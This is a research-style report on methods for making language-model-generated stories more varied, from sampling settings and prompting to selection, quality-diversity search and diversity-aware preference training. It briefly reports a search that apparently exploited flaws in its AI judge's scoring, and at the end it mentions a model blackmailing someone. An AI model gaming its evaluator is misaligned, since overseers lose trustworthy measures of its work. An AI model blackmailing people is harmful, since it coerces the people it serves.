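At T = 1 the program uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most probable token, and higher ones shift it towards less probable tokens. Suppose a draft of the nurse story has reached "Sarah went to find the". The model gives "supervisor" 90 per cent and "doctor" 9 per cent, and spreads the last 1 per cent evenly over 100,000 other tokens, nearly all of which would be nonsense here.

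| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervisor | 99% | 90% | 77% | 28% |
| doctor | 1% | 9% | 11% | 6% |
| all the others together | 0% | 1% | 12% | 66% |

At a temperature of 1.2, the doctor becomes slightly more likely. At 1.5, the doctor is less likely than at the start, because each of the 100,000 other tokens has gained slightly and together they hold two thirds of the probability. Real models have less regular tails, but *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same pattern, with a few very likely tokens followed by a long tail that mixes sensible tokens with senseless ones.

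The usual remedy is to cut off the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. But a cutoff works well only if sensible tokens rank above nonsensical ones, and in the 14 models that Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied, they often didn't. Larger models did only slightly better. When the ranking is wrong, any cutoff either admits nonsense or loses good continuations, and the losses compound over a long text. If a cutoff loses a tenth of the good continuations at each of 50 steps, only 0.9⁵⁰ of them remain, about half of one per cent.

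Even a sensible rare word seldom changes the plot. If the program draws "doctor", the model computes new probabilities from everything written so far, and a doctor can thank Sarah for her honesty and find a hostel place as easily as a supervisor can. The ending changes only if many later words move the story in the same new direction. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) illustrates this with stories by a small Llama model that differ in their details but follow the same plot.

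Thennal D K and Hatzel tested temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, combined with four top-p settings, on three versions of one small OLMo model. Top-p had no consistent effect. Temperature mattered only for the version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning alone. The judge rated that version's two stories for a prompt as closer to each other than to a rival's in 99 per cent of cases at 0.2 and 77 per cent at 1.0. The versions with preference tuning hardly changed. Azad and Baten's more hopeful result came partly from short tasks such as slogans, where changing one word can change the idea.

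Some developers can no longer adjust sampling settings. According to OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k.

### Asking for several stories at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for the taste for familiar text that may lead preference tuning to flatten fiction. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found that the raters tended to call the more typical answer more helpful. If several stories are equally good apart from this, preference tuning changes the base model's probability for each story, π_base, to

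π_tuned(story) ∝ π_base(story)^γ, with γ > 1

Suppose the base model writes 60 reconciliations for every 40 open endings. With γ = 5, the tuned model writes 88 for every 12. The effect resembles sampling at a low temperature, but it applies to whole stories, so raising the temperature for individual words doesn't simply reverse it.

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, a prompt that asks the model for five responses, each with a stated probability, and tells it to sample them at random, either from all possible responses or only from those with a probability below 0.10. They reason that a model tends to give the most typical reply, which is a typical story when the prompt asks for one story but a range of stories when it asks for a distribution. When they asked for US states this way, the stated probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large body of training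 text. Nobody has made that comparison for plots, and giving a story a low probability, such as 0.07, may do little more than prompt the model to write something unusual.

The researchers had each model write 30 stories for each of 100 openings. The table gives the mean pairwise distance between the stories as a percentage, with an LLM judge's quality score in brackets.

| Generator | One story per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
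|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 (59.7) | 27.8 (54.9) | 29.2 (54.5) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.0 (62.2) | 26.4 (59.8) | 32.4 (58.9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 (65.8) | 29.6 (66.2) | 34.6 (65.9) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 (63.0) | 41.8 (59.0) | 49.0 (58.2) |

Quality fell for three of the four. Asking for five more stories in each later turn of the conversation recovered most of the loss. With GPT-4.1, this version scored 30.8 for distance and 58.9 for quality.

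Human readers saw a smaller improvement than the automatic score showed. Thirty readers rated how much the plots differed in pairs of DeepSeek-R1's stories, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. The plain list had raised the automatic score by more than two thirds but barely changed the readers' ratings, so much of that gain was probably in setting and wording. The gain from adding probabilities seems real but modest, and is based on 30 pairs per method.

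The published examples are livelier than one would expect from those numbers. Given the opening "Without a goodbye", ordinary prompting produced three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes from her side of the bed. The new prompt produced a friend's email about moving to Patagonia, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses at the turntables. For another opening, "Are there children?", it produced a drone operator who finds small heat signatures at a site he is supposed to destroy. This more unusual premise poses a serious moral problem, but it evidently didn't stop the model from explaining too much, since the narrator then says that "the ethical dilemma hit him like a physical blow".

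It is also unclear how much the stated probabilities add in general. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93 per cent of the correct answers and the version with probabilities covered 87 per cent. With a small Llama model, the two were nearly equal. Stories differ a good deal from questions with a fixed list of answers, though, and human ratings for stories were better with the probabilities.

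Zhang and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems produced this way. After training on 1,000 problems that a generator had written one at a time, models averaged 30.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, down from 32.8 per cent before the training. Problems from plain lists raised the average to 34.3 per cent, and problems from lists with probabilities raised it to 36.1 per cent. The experiment shows that sameness in synthetic data can make the trained model perform worse, but it would be rash to expect the same results from fiction.

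Five long stories don't fit comfortably into one reply, and Zhang and colleagues found that quality drops when the list gets too long. A developer who wants 5,000-word stories could ask for five outlines with probabilities, then have the generator write each story separately.

### Showing the generator its earlier stories

In sequential prompting, the generator is given the stories it has already written and told to write a different one. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) reports an early success with two small models, whose second responses were on average more diverse than their first. But the researchers prompted the models to avoid repeating phrases and had been looking at repeated grammatical patterns, so the result is mostly evidence about wording.

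Thennal D K and Hatzel tried a stronger version. They divided their models into three pools: four leading models (including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2), some mid-sized open ones, and the small OLMo versions. The models in each pool took turns writing. Each was given every earlier story for the same premise, including those by the other models, and told to make its own as different as possible. Each model's stories became less alike, though they mostly remained closer to each other than to the other models' stories. As a group, the models' stories stayed far closer to one another than to the human ones, and overall diversity barely improved.

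The judge in this test was a small model that agreed with people 77 per cent of the time, the lowest rate of the study's three automatic judges, so it may have missed some real differences. The stories were also only a few hundred words long. Even so, human authors had written stories that differed from one another within the same limits, without seeing each other's work.

Part of the difficulty may be that "different" is too vague. A generator that has just written about Sarah and a blood pressure reading can comply by writing about Tomasz and an oxygen level. An instruction such as "in the last twenty stories the colleague confessed, so in this one she doesn't" is harder to satisfy with such a superficial change. It is also much shorter than twenty full stories, which would total about 100,000 words at the length used in StoryScope. The tally of endings suggested for the agent simulations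 could be used to write such instructions.

Pooling text from several models can also help, but it only reduces habits that the models don't share. Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 open models for *Language Models are Lazy Poets*. Gemma models used the word "plea" in 26 to 53 per cent of their poems, and no other model used it in more than 2 per cent. If Gemma wrote only a fifth of a collection, "plea" would appear in roughly a tenth of the poems at most. But every model used "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems, so the word would appear in more than 40 per cent of any mixture.

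Stories seem to have more of the repetition that is shared between models. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sampled 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 words, with little difference between the models. The words include the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the jobs "clockmaker" and "librarian", and "lighthouse". The study used only five prompts, so a developer with thousands of premises would probably see less repetition.

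### Choosing from a large pool

The simplest way to select for variety is to remove near-duplicates, including retellings that a count of shared words would miss. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) describes a more careful check to keep test stories out of a training set. After a filter based on wording had run, the researchers ranked the remaining pairs of stories by the short runs of letters they shared and read the closest pairs themselves. They counted two stories as duplicates only if the characters, the order of events and the resolution all matched. This removed another 19 stories and left 220.

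By that standard, Sarah's story and Tomasz's are duplicates if both end in a confession and a place in a hostel. A developer who applied it to ten thousand drafts from one premise might have very few left. That number would fairly reflect the drafts' value, but the developer would have to generate many drafts for each story kept.

A different approach is to pick the stories that lie farthest apart. The program starts a set S with any story. At each step it looks at every remaining draft x, finds the chosen story y that is closest to it, and adds the draft for which this distance d is greatest:

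next story = argmaxₓ min_y d(x, y), with y in S

This method first chooses the drafts least like those already in the set. It is fast, but the developer has to remove broken stories beforehand, because they also look unusual and would be chosen. Distances based on StoryScope's questions about plot and character would work better than distances between ordinary embeddings, which can favor a story with a new setting over one in which a character makes a new decision.

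The cost of selection depends on how often the generator writes what the developer wants. If a share q of the drafts qualifies, collecting n stories takes about n/q drafts. By the rough estimate given earlier, perhaps 9 per cent of model-written stories have both an ambivalent protagonist and a narrator who doesn't comment on the theme. Collecting 4,000 of them would take about 44,000 drafts, or about $3,800 at StoryScope's cost per story, which includes analysis. If only 1 per cent qualified, it would cost about $34,000.

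When a developer selects for rare stories, the judge's mistakes matter more than the cost of running it. Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 drafts are truly ambiguous, and an LLM judge recognises 90 per cent of these but also accepts 5 per cent of the others. It keeps 900 ambiguous stories and 4,950 that are not, so about 85 per cent of the collection is mistakes even though the judge sounds accurate. The developer should therefore have people read a sample of what the judge has kept.

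### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search combines selection with new writing. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) applied a well-known version of it, MAP-Elites, to short stories about a spy and a politician. The researchers divided the possible stories into a grid of 100 cells, with romance to horror along one side and happy to tragic endings along the other. They wrote three example stories to start from, and the program then repeated four steps:

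1. Pick a story from the grid at random.
2. Put it in a prompt and have a language model write a new story in response.
3. Have another model judge the new story's quality, genre and ending.
4. Place the new story in the matching cell if the cell is empty or holds a worse story, and otherwise discard it.

After 2,000 rounds, the search had filled more of the grid with high-scoring stories than either ordinary prompting or a search for quality alone had. But the judge that awarded those scores had also guided the search. When the researchers and some colleagues rated texts without knowing which method had produced them, the search scored 0.772 for quality and variety combined. Repeated prompting with the same three examples scored 0.767, and its texts had slightly higher average quality. The researchers also suspected that the search was exploiting flaws in the judge's scoring, because the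 judge's highest scores matched human opinion less well than its other scores.

In a second experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems for a grid of five forms and five moods. The search did much better than asking for 200 poems with no guidance. But asking GPT-4 directly for a poem in a randomly chosen form and mood did about as well as the best version of the search. With a capable generator, a developer should probably first ask directly for text that fits each cell of the grid, then use the search only for cells that stay empty.

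Later work has extended the method, mostly outside fiction. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses such a grid to build training data for reasoning problems. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) adds a cell to the grid when an output falls far from all existing cells. It also scores each entry three times and uses the median, so that an entry can't keep its cell because of one lucky score. *StorySpark* (2026) applies evolutionary search to story premises.

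### The night nurse on a grid

For the night nurse story, one axis of the grid could be what Emily's lie leads to, and the other who the narrator sympathizes with.

| What the lie leads to | Narrator favours Emily | Narrator favours nobody | Narrator favours the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old man gets a bed and nobody goes without | He sleeps until noon, and Emily brings him a second breakfast | Sarah sees the false reading, then the empty bed next to his, and carries on with her round | Sarah reports Emily anyway and sleeps well |
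| The old man gets a bed and a sicker woman waits in the corridor | The story stays at his bedside and passes her trolley once | The story gives each of them the same night, hour by hour | The story stays with the woman's daughter |
| The doctor trusts the chart, and the treatment harms the old man | Emily sits with him and thinks about the last man they sent out in January | The entry, the fluids and his breathing, in order | Every time he gasps, the story returns to the figure she wrote |

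The flat version belongs in or near the top left corner, and most drafts would probably land there too. A narrator with no opinion can still report events that leave only one possible verdict, so the middle column doesn't guarantee ambiguity. The bottom left cell may be more promising, because the narrator is fond of Emily while the facts are against her, which gives a reader reason to argue with the narrator.

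A grid could also target ambiguity more directly if one side were the share of readers who think Emily was right, instead of the narrator's sympathy. Within each outcome, the developer could then keep the stories that divide readers about equally. Nobody seems to have tried either version. The closest attempt is a test in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* that sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero. Many of the stories left out the relationship between the two and were only about the hero. A nurse grid could go wrong in the same way if the easiest way to favour Emily were to leave out the woman in the corridor. To prevent this, the quality judge would have to reject any story that omits someone in the premise.

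The grid has one clear advantage over an ordinary quality filter, which ranks all the drafts together. Human raters and LLM judges both tend to score predictable stories higher, so such a filter is likely to discard the unusual drafts first. Suppose 8,200 of 9,000 nurse stories fall in the top left cell, which holds the usual story, and 100 fall in each of the other eight. The 180 highest-scoring drafts could easily all come from the top left cell. Taking the best 20 from each cell also gives 180 stories, but only 20 of them are versions of the usual one. Within each cell, the selection still depends on the judge, which may give the highest score to the tidiest version of an untidy outcome.

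Neither method can keep a story that the generator never writes. The poems that Matthews and Hamilton collected are somewhat encouraging, because even the most repetitive models had a long tail of rare words and rhymes. We don't know whether plots have a similar tail, and if they do, it may be too thin to use. If Emily lies, does harm and feels no need to confess in one draft out of 100,000, then 40,000 drafts have about a one in three chance of including at least one such story.

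Search can also look more productive than it is. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, the collection kept growing throughout the run, but its diversity changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. New entries were probably different enough from their nearest neighbours to be added, but still within the range the collection already covered. A search on the nurse premise could likewise keep adding stories that differ only in why Emily confesses.

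## Training the generator to vary its stories

Selection and search help only if the generator sometimes writes an unusual story. A developer who can change the generator's weights can make such stories more common by including variety in the training objective. Most methods for doing this alter preference tuning, which many researchers blame for the sameness of model-written stories.

### Where the sameness comes from

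In *Narrative Flattening*, Li and colleagues had versions of one OLMo model from four successive stages of its training continue the openings of human stories. One measure was how unevenly a story moves between topics. Human authors tend to stay with a subject for several sentences and then jump, while a flat story moves in steps of similar size. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model's continuations were 8 per cent less uneven than the human ones. The gap grew to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and about 22 per cent after the later stages, so roughly a third of the loss existed before post-training. Some of the increase at supervised fine-tuning may come from a change in prompt format at that stage.

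Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of 11 words that recur in their 20,000 model-written stories. Just over half of the stories feature a lighthouse, and the name Elias is about 900 times as common in them as in contemporary novels. OLMo 3's training data is public, so they could search it for the 11 words. The words are rare in the pretraining text. In the post-training data, 3,053 of the 78,958 stories, or just under 4 per cent, contain at least one. The share rises from 3 per cent in supervised fine-tuning to 8 per cent in preference tuning and 11 per cent in reinforcement learning, and the last two stages together contain only about 10,000 stories.

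A few thousand stories therefore seem to have had a large influence, but their number alone can't explain it, because lighthouses are much less common even in the last stage's data than in the models' output. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from the fan fiction and adult material in the rest of the data, which leaves the lighthouse as a safe choice, but they did not test this. They also counted only the winning answer in each preference pair, so we don't know whether lighthouse stories won more often than they lost.

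The mathematics of preference tuning does allow a rare pattern to take over. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, give the ideal result of tuning with a reward r as

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y) / β)

Here p₀(y) and p(y) are the probabilities of story y before and after tuning, and β controls how close the generator must stay to its starting point. A slight but consistent preference in the reward can make one feature dominate the stories. Suppose that 4 per cent of a generator's stories feature a lighthouse, and that these earn a reward 0.5 higher than the others. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds of a lighthouse rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and the share of lighthouse stories goes from 4 to 86 per cent.

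### Counting only the good stories

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers had Llama models from different stages of post-training write stories for 100 prompts, then asked GPT-4.1 mini to rate each story's quality and how similar pairs of stories were. Preference-tuned models were 2.39 standard deviations less varied than models with only supervised fine-tuning when judged on similarity alone, but 1.54 standard deviations more varied when quality was also taken into account.

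The second measure multiplies the difference between two stories by the quality V of each:

d = V₁ × V₂ × (1 − similarity)

Suppose a generator's stories have a quality of 0.5 and differ by 0.6 on average. The measure gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. If preference tuning raises the quality to 0.8 and halves the difference to 0.3, the measure rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.19, even though the stories are less varied.

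Both findings can be true, and which one matters depends on what the stories are for. Someone who asks for four stories and reads all four needs them to be good as well as different. A developer building a training set can throw bad drafts away, so variety among the good ones matters more. Shypula and colleagues measured this kind of variety in computer programs and found that, among the programs that ran, those by preference-tuned models were more often duplicates. They did not repeat the check for stories, which would be harder because an LLM judge may score a story higher for being typical.

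*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) also found no collapse. After preference tuning, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave as many answers that differed in ways that matter for the task as it had before, or more. But the model had already been through preference tuning before the experiment, so much of the loss of variety may have happened earlier.

### A rare good story over a common poor one

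Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a widely used method of training on pairs of answers. For a winning story w and a losing story l, it minimises

ℓ = −log σ(β log [p(w) / p₀(w)] − β log [p(l) / p₀(l)])

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss ℓ falls when the winner gains probability relative to the loser. When the pairs come from the generator's own answers, developers usually take the highest-scoring answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. Lanchantin and colleagues keep this loss and change only how they choose the pair. Their method, DivPO, has four steps:

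1. The generator writes a pool of answers to one prompt.
2. A reward model scores each answer for quality.
3. Answers with scores near the top of the range form one group, and those near the bottom form another. A setting called ρ fixes how much of the range each group covers.
4. The rarest answer in the top group wins, and the most common answer in the bottom group loses.

An answer can count as rare because the generator gives it a low probability, because its words are uncommon in the pool, or because an LLM judge picks it out. Here is an invented pool of six night nurse stories:

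| Story | Quality | Rarity |
|---|---|---|
| A. Emily confesses, and the supervisor finds a hostel place | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| B. Emily confesses, and a charity finds the old man a room | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| C. The doctor trusts the chart, and the treatment harms the old man | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| D. Sarah says nothing, and a sicker woman waits in the corridor | 0.70 | 2.6 |
| E. Emily confesses twice, in nearly the same words | 0.30 | 1.1 |
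| F. The story turns into a list of hospital departments | 0.10 | 4.0 |

Ordinary DPO would prefer A to F, which teaches the generator to write about hostels and avoid nonsense. The quality scores span 0.8, so with ρ at 30 per cent each group covers a range of 0.24. Stories A to D are in the top group, and E and F are in the bottom one. DivPO then prefers C to E. F is the rarest story, but DivPO can't choose it as the preferred one because it isn't in the top group.

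With ρ at 10 per cent, only A and B qualify as good, so B beats F and the generator learns to replace the hostel with a charity. The reward model matters as much as ρ. One that favours tidy stories might score C and D lower for their unhappy endings, which would keep them out of the top group even with ρ at 30 per cent.

Lanchantin and colleagues report that DivPO increased story diversity by 74.6 per cent compared with DPO, while quality fell by 6.4 per cent. Each "story" was a list of five keywords for a given title, and diversity was the number of different words across 16 lists. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO lists contained 31 different words and the DivPO lists contained 58. The word "witness" appeared in 11 of the 16 DPO lists.

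To get full stories, the researchers gave each model's keywords to the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which wrote a paragraph from each list. The gains were much smaller.

| Source of the keywords | Different words in 16 stories | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

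At 30 per cent, the setting behind the headline figure, DivPO's stories had 15 per cent more distinct words than DPO's and a quality score about 2 per cent lower, but nobody compared their plots. The experiment in effect trained a model that writes seeds, and DivPO may be most useful in that role. In a separate test on short character descriptions, DivPO raised the average share of unique names, cities and jobs from 9 per cent with DPO to 54 per cent.

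### Giving unusual winners more weight

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) keep the same training pairs but change how much weight each one gets. They trained on stories from r/WritingPrompts, where many people answer the same prompt and readers vote on the results. This avoids a weakness of training on published fiction, which offers only one human story for each request.

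Each story has a deviation δ, its average distance in meaning or style from the other answers to its prompt. The new loss for a pair is the DPO loss multiplied by the winner's deviation:

L = δ(w) × ℓ

The researchers rescale the deviations so that the smallest is 0 and the average is 1. If four stories have deviations (average distances) of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, subtracting 0.2 and rescaling gives weights of 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 2.67. The generator learns nothing from a pair in which the most typical story is preferred. A pair in which the most unusual story is preferred counts four times as much as one in which either of the middle two is. With only four answers per prompt, quality dropped, probably because so many pairs had a weight of 0. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but lost some of the variety.

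The best version, based on Llama 3.1 8B, wrote stories nearly as varied in meaning as those by human authors, and its quality score was only slightly below GPT-4o's. In blind comparisons between sets of four stories, judges always rated its set more diverse than GPT-4o's. They rated it more diverse than ordinary DPO's set in 62 per cent of comparisons and less diverse in 26 per cent. The judges were five of the researchers, and their agreement on the DPO comparison was low.

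One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." All four of GPT-4o's stories are about a new leader or heir who doubts himself, and in three of them a loved one reassures him. The new model wrote about a president who can't bring himself to take a life, a bear prince facing an arranged marriage, a couple sheltering from a storm, and a child whose family hunts sea spirits. The president story has the most promising moral problem of the eight, but the last two stories don't seem to include a king.

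Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, replace the single weight with a sum of four:

L = (λ_d δ + λ_n ν + λ_s ξ + λ_q γ) × ℓ

All four scores describe the winning answer. Diversity (δ) is again its distance from other answers. Novelty (ν) is how far the spread of word meanings within it differs from the norm for that prompt, surprise (ξ) is how improbable it is according to another language model, and quality (γ) is a reward model's score. A developer sets the four λ values. Setting λ_d to 1 and the rest to 0 gives Chung and colleagues' loss.

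An unusual winning answer might score 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, and a typical one 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, where the last score is quality. If quality has no weight and the other scores each have a weight of 1, the unusual answer counts four times as much as the typical one (1.6 against 0.4). Giving quality a weight of 1 as well reduces this to about 1.7 times (2.0 against 1.2). The experiments followed this pattern, as models trained with the quality term wrote better answers but lost some novelty, diversity or surprise. In 320 blind comparisons, the version trained without the quality term beat every baseline for creativity, including GPT-4o.

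Those comparisons used sentence completions, and most of the training data came from psychological tests of creativity, so they are weak evidence about stories. The researchers also noticed that their models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic answers, even to harmless prompts. A developer would need to check the stories for such content before using them as training data.

Neither weighted method changes which answer wins, a limitation that DivPO avoids. If Reddit's readers prefer the nurse story in which everyone is forgiven to the one in which Emily's lie harms the old man, the second story loses, and its rarity doesn't enter the formula.

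### Rewarding a group of stories

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos reward variety directly, across ten stories for the same prompt. Their method, DivLM, begins with continued pretraining of a base model on 18 million tokens of novels and stories. This widens the range of what it writes, but a base model doesn't follow instructions well. The researchers restore that ability by arithmetic on the weights. They subtract the original base model's weights from those of the assistant version, and add part of the difference to the newly trained model:

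θ_new = θ_trained + s (θ_assistant − θ_base)

The generator follows instructions reliably with s at 1, but it is harder to make varied. With s at 0.4 or lower, its quality never stayed at or above the minimum long enough to train for variety. The final setting was 0.6.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which uses the same group-based algorithm as POLARIS. An LLM judge checks whether each story fits the prompt, is complete and contains no remarks about itself. Stories that pass at least two of these checks also receive a diversity reward, which is the average of one score each for genre, tone, narrative style and names. There are nine genres, three tones (humorous, sombre and neutral) and three styles (descriptive, action-focused and dialogue-heavy).

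For the three fixed lists, the reward is highest when the stories in a group are spread as evenly as possible across each list. Ten stories, for example, should split four, three and three among the tones. If all ten are sombre, each gets a tone score of 0. The name score is stricter. If a story's only name also appears in one of the other nine, that story gets (1 − 1/9)⁵, or 0.55. If all ten share the name, each gets 0.

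The table compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 new prompts. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) introduces DQO, a method that rewards both the quality of responses and how much the responses in a group differ in meaning.

| Version | Quality | Diversity reward | Distance in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.125 |
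| Continued pretraining only | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.174 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.167 |
| DQO | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.135 |
| Chung and colleagues' weighted DPO | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.236 |
| DivLM | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.226 |
| Human stories | – | – | 0.297 |

Training on the reward was bound to raise DivLM's score on it. The distance in meaning is more independent evidence, and it rose from 42 per cent of the human level to 76 per cent. Human readers rated the diversity of groups of five stories at 3.9 out of five for DivLM, 3.0 for weighted DPO and 2.8 for DQO. Gains were smaller on a Gemma model, for which the researchers had not adjusted the settings.

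Weighted DPO did far worse here than in Chung and colleagues' study. The judge rated fewer than 2 per cent of its stories complete, and readers gave them 1.8 out of five for quality. The new training data may be partly responsible, but Chung and colleagues may also have missed unfinished stories. Their judges read summaries instead of full stories, and a summary can hide that a story breaks off. Their automatic score came from a model that predicts Reddit votes, which may not penalise unfinished stories either.

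### Borrowing from the base model

Base models write more varied stories than the assistants made from them but are harder to control. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) teaches an assistant to imitate its base model for parts of a text. The two models write the training texts together. The base model supplies a word where many continuations are plausible, and the assistant supplies punctuation and the more predictable words. A program puts markers around the base model's passages, and the assistant trains on 12,000 of these marked texts. After training, the assistant writes alone and inserts the markers itself.

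The researchers measure plot variety by having GPT-5 mini turn each story into a graph of characters, places and events, with the names removed, and estimate how many changes would turn one graph into another. Training raised the average distance between graphs from 0.37 to 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B. Training on the same texts without the markers raised it to 0.52, so most of the gain came from the base model's words. The markers seem to help more with quality. The Llama trained by Ismayilzada and colleagues' method reached 0.51, which is some evidence that their method also makes stories more varied.

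Quality fell mainly in relevance to the prompt, from 3.99 to 3.39 out of five. With Qwen3 32B, one of the two largest models tested, the distance barely changed (from 0.47 to 0.48) and quality declined on every measure. It is therefore uncertain whether the method suits stronger generators. The data for Qwen3 32B came from an older model because its own base version is not public.

Three students compared groups of five very short stories for 50 prompts. They judged the new model's stories more creative in 70.3 per cent of cases and more diverse in 57.4 per cent, though the diversity result could be due to chance. The students agreed with each other about quality less often than if they had answered at random, so Sahu and colleagues left quality out of the results.

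### Different lengths that look like variety

Variety scores can change because stories get longer or shorter. *Diverse, not Short*, the study of small models rewriting their own answers, found that common diversity measures such as distinct-n favour short texts, and that reward models can too. A generator trained on pairs chosen by such a score may learn to write shorter stories. To counter this, the study chose pairs in which both answers were about equally long.

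Other measures favour long texts. If a program measures rarity by the negative logarithm of a story's whole probability, a 500-token story that averages 2 per token scores 1,000, and a 1,000-token story that averages 1.5 scores 1,500. The longer story counts as rarer even though its tokens are easier to predict on average. Lanchantin and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using lists of exactly five words, but a developer who applied DivPO to full stories would face it. A count of different words also rises with length, which may account for some of the gain in their paragraphs.

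Sahu and colleagues divide the number of changes between two graphs by the size of the larger graph, so that long stories don't look different just because they contain more events. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos give a fixed penalty to stories with serious faults, including an unacceptable length, which stops the generator from earning the diversity reward with text fragments.

### Ten genres and one verdict

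The methods differ most in what they treat as variety.

| Method | What counts as variety |
|---|---|
| DivPO | Low probability, uncommon words or an LLM judge's choice |
| Weighted DPO | Distance in meaning and style |
| Creative Preference Optimization | Distance in meaning, an unusual spread of word meanings, surprise |
| DQO | Spread of meanings |
| DivLM | Genre, tone, narrative style and names |
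| CreativeInstruct | No explicit target; the model imitates its base version |

The diversity reward doesn't measure how a story ends or how it judges its characters. Suppose DivLM's generator writes ten versions of the night nurse story. One is a western in which the town doctor's assistant alters a ledger, another is set on a space station, and a third is a ghost story. The tones and styles each split four, three and three, and no two stories share a name. In all ten, the person who falsified the record confesses and everyone forgives her. This group earns the full diversity reward. A group that differed only in having ten different endings would earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor varied endings.

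The evidence suggests that more variety in genre will not bring more variety in verdicts. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos replaced their four-part reward with distance in meaning, that distance rose as intended, but the score for varied narrative style fell from 0.29 in the original assistant to 0.24. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories still converged on similar emotional arcs and types of opening after training designed to preserve diversity, and verdicts could easily converge too.

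To reward varied verdicts, the developer would first need to know how readers judge each story. The panel of readers suggested earlier for deciding when to stop revising could provide those judgments. The developer would then sort the stories by whether most readers approve of Emily, most disapprove, or readers are divided. These three groups could become a fifth part of DivLM's reward, with a target of four, three and three, like the one for tone. DivPO could also use them, by treating a story as rare when few others in the pool fall into the same group.

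Adding up the readers' votes across the ten stories would not work, because two different sets of stories can both give an even split. In one, everyone approves in five stories and disapproves in the other five, so the verdicts vary but no story is ambiguous. In the other, each story divides its readers evenly, so all ten are ambiguous in the same way.

The quality checks would also need to change. In DivLM, a story that the judge marks as incomplete loses a third of a point. With five parts in the diversity reward, a varied verdict could earn at most a fifth of a point, less than that penalty. If the judge treats open endings as incomplete, the generator will learn to avoid them. The judge therefore has to distinguish a story that stops before Sarah decides from one that stops mid-sentence.

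The generator could also easily get varied verdicts by changing the facts. For example, readers would easily condemn Emily if she falsified the record for money, and easily excuse her if nobody else needed the bed. A check should confirm that every story keeps the premise and everyone it affects. With DivLM's 3,000 prompts, ten stories per prompt and five readers per story, one pass of the method would also take 150,000 readings. At Lambert's prices for comparisons, these would cost under $1,500 with language models and at least $150,000 with people, so people could check only a sample.

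Some premises should not lead to varied verdicts. If Emily were poisoning her patients, this reward would train the generator to excuse her in about a third of its stories. A developer could limit the reward to premises that pass the logical check De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used, but that check also passes conflicts in which one side is much stronger, so someone would still have to read the premises before training.

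## What the stories do to the model trained on them

So many readings are worthwhile only if training on more ambiguous stories produces a better model. Researchers have judged most of the methods described so far by the stories alone, using readers, LLM judges or measures of variety. To find out which stories are better training data, they would have to train a separate model on each version and compare the models. They would also have to decide what the trained model is for, because the same stories could make it better at predicting human fiction without making it less likely to blackmail someone.

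### Seven levels of variety

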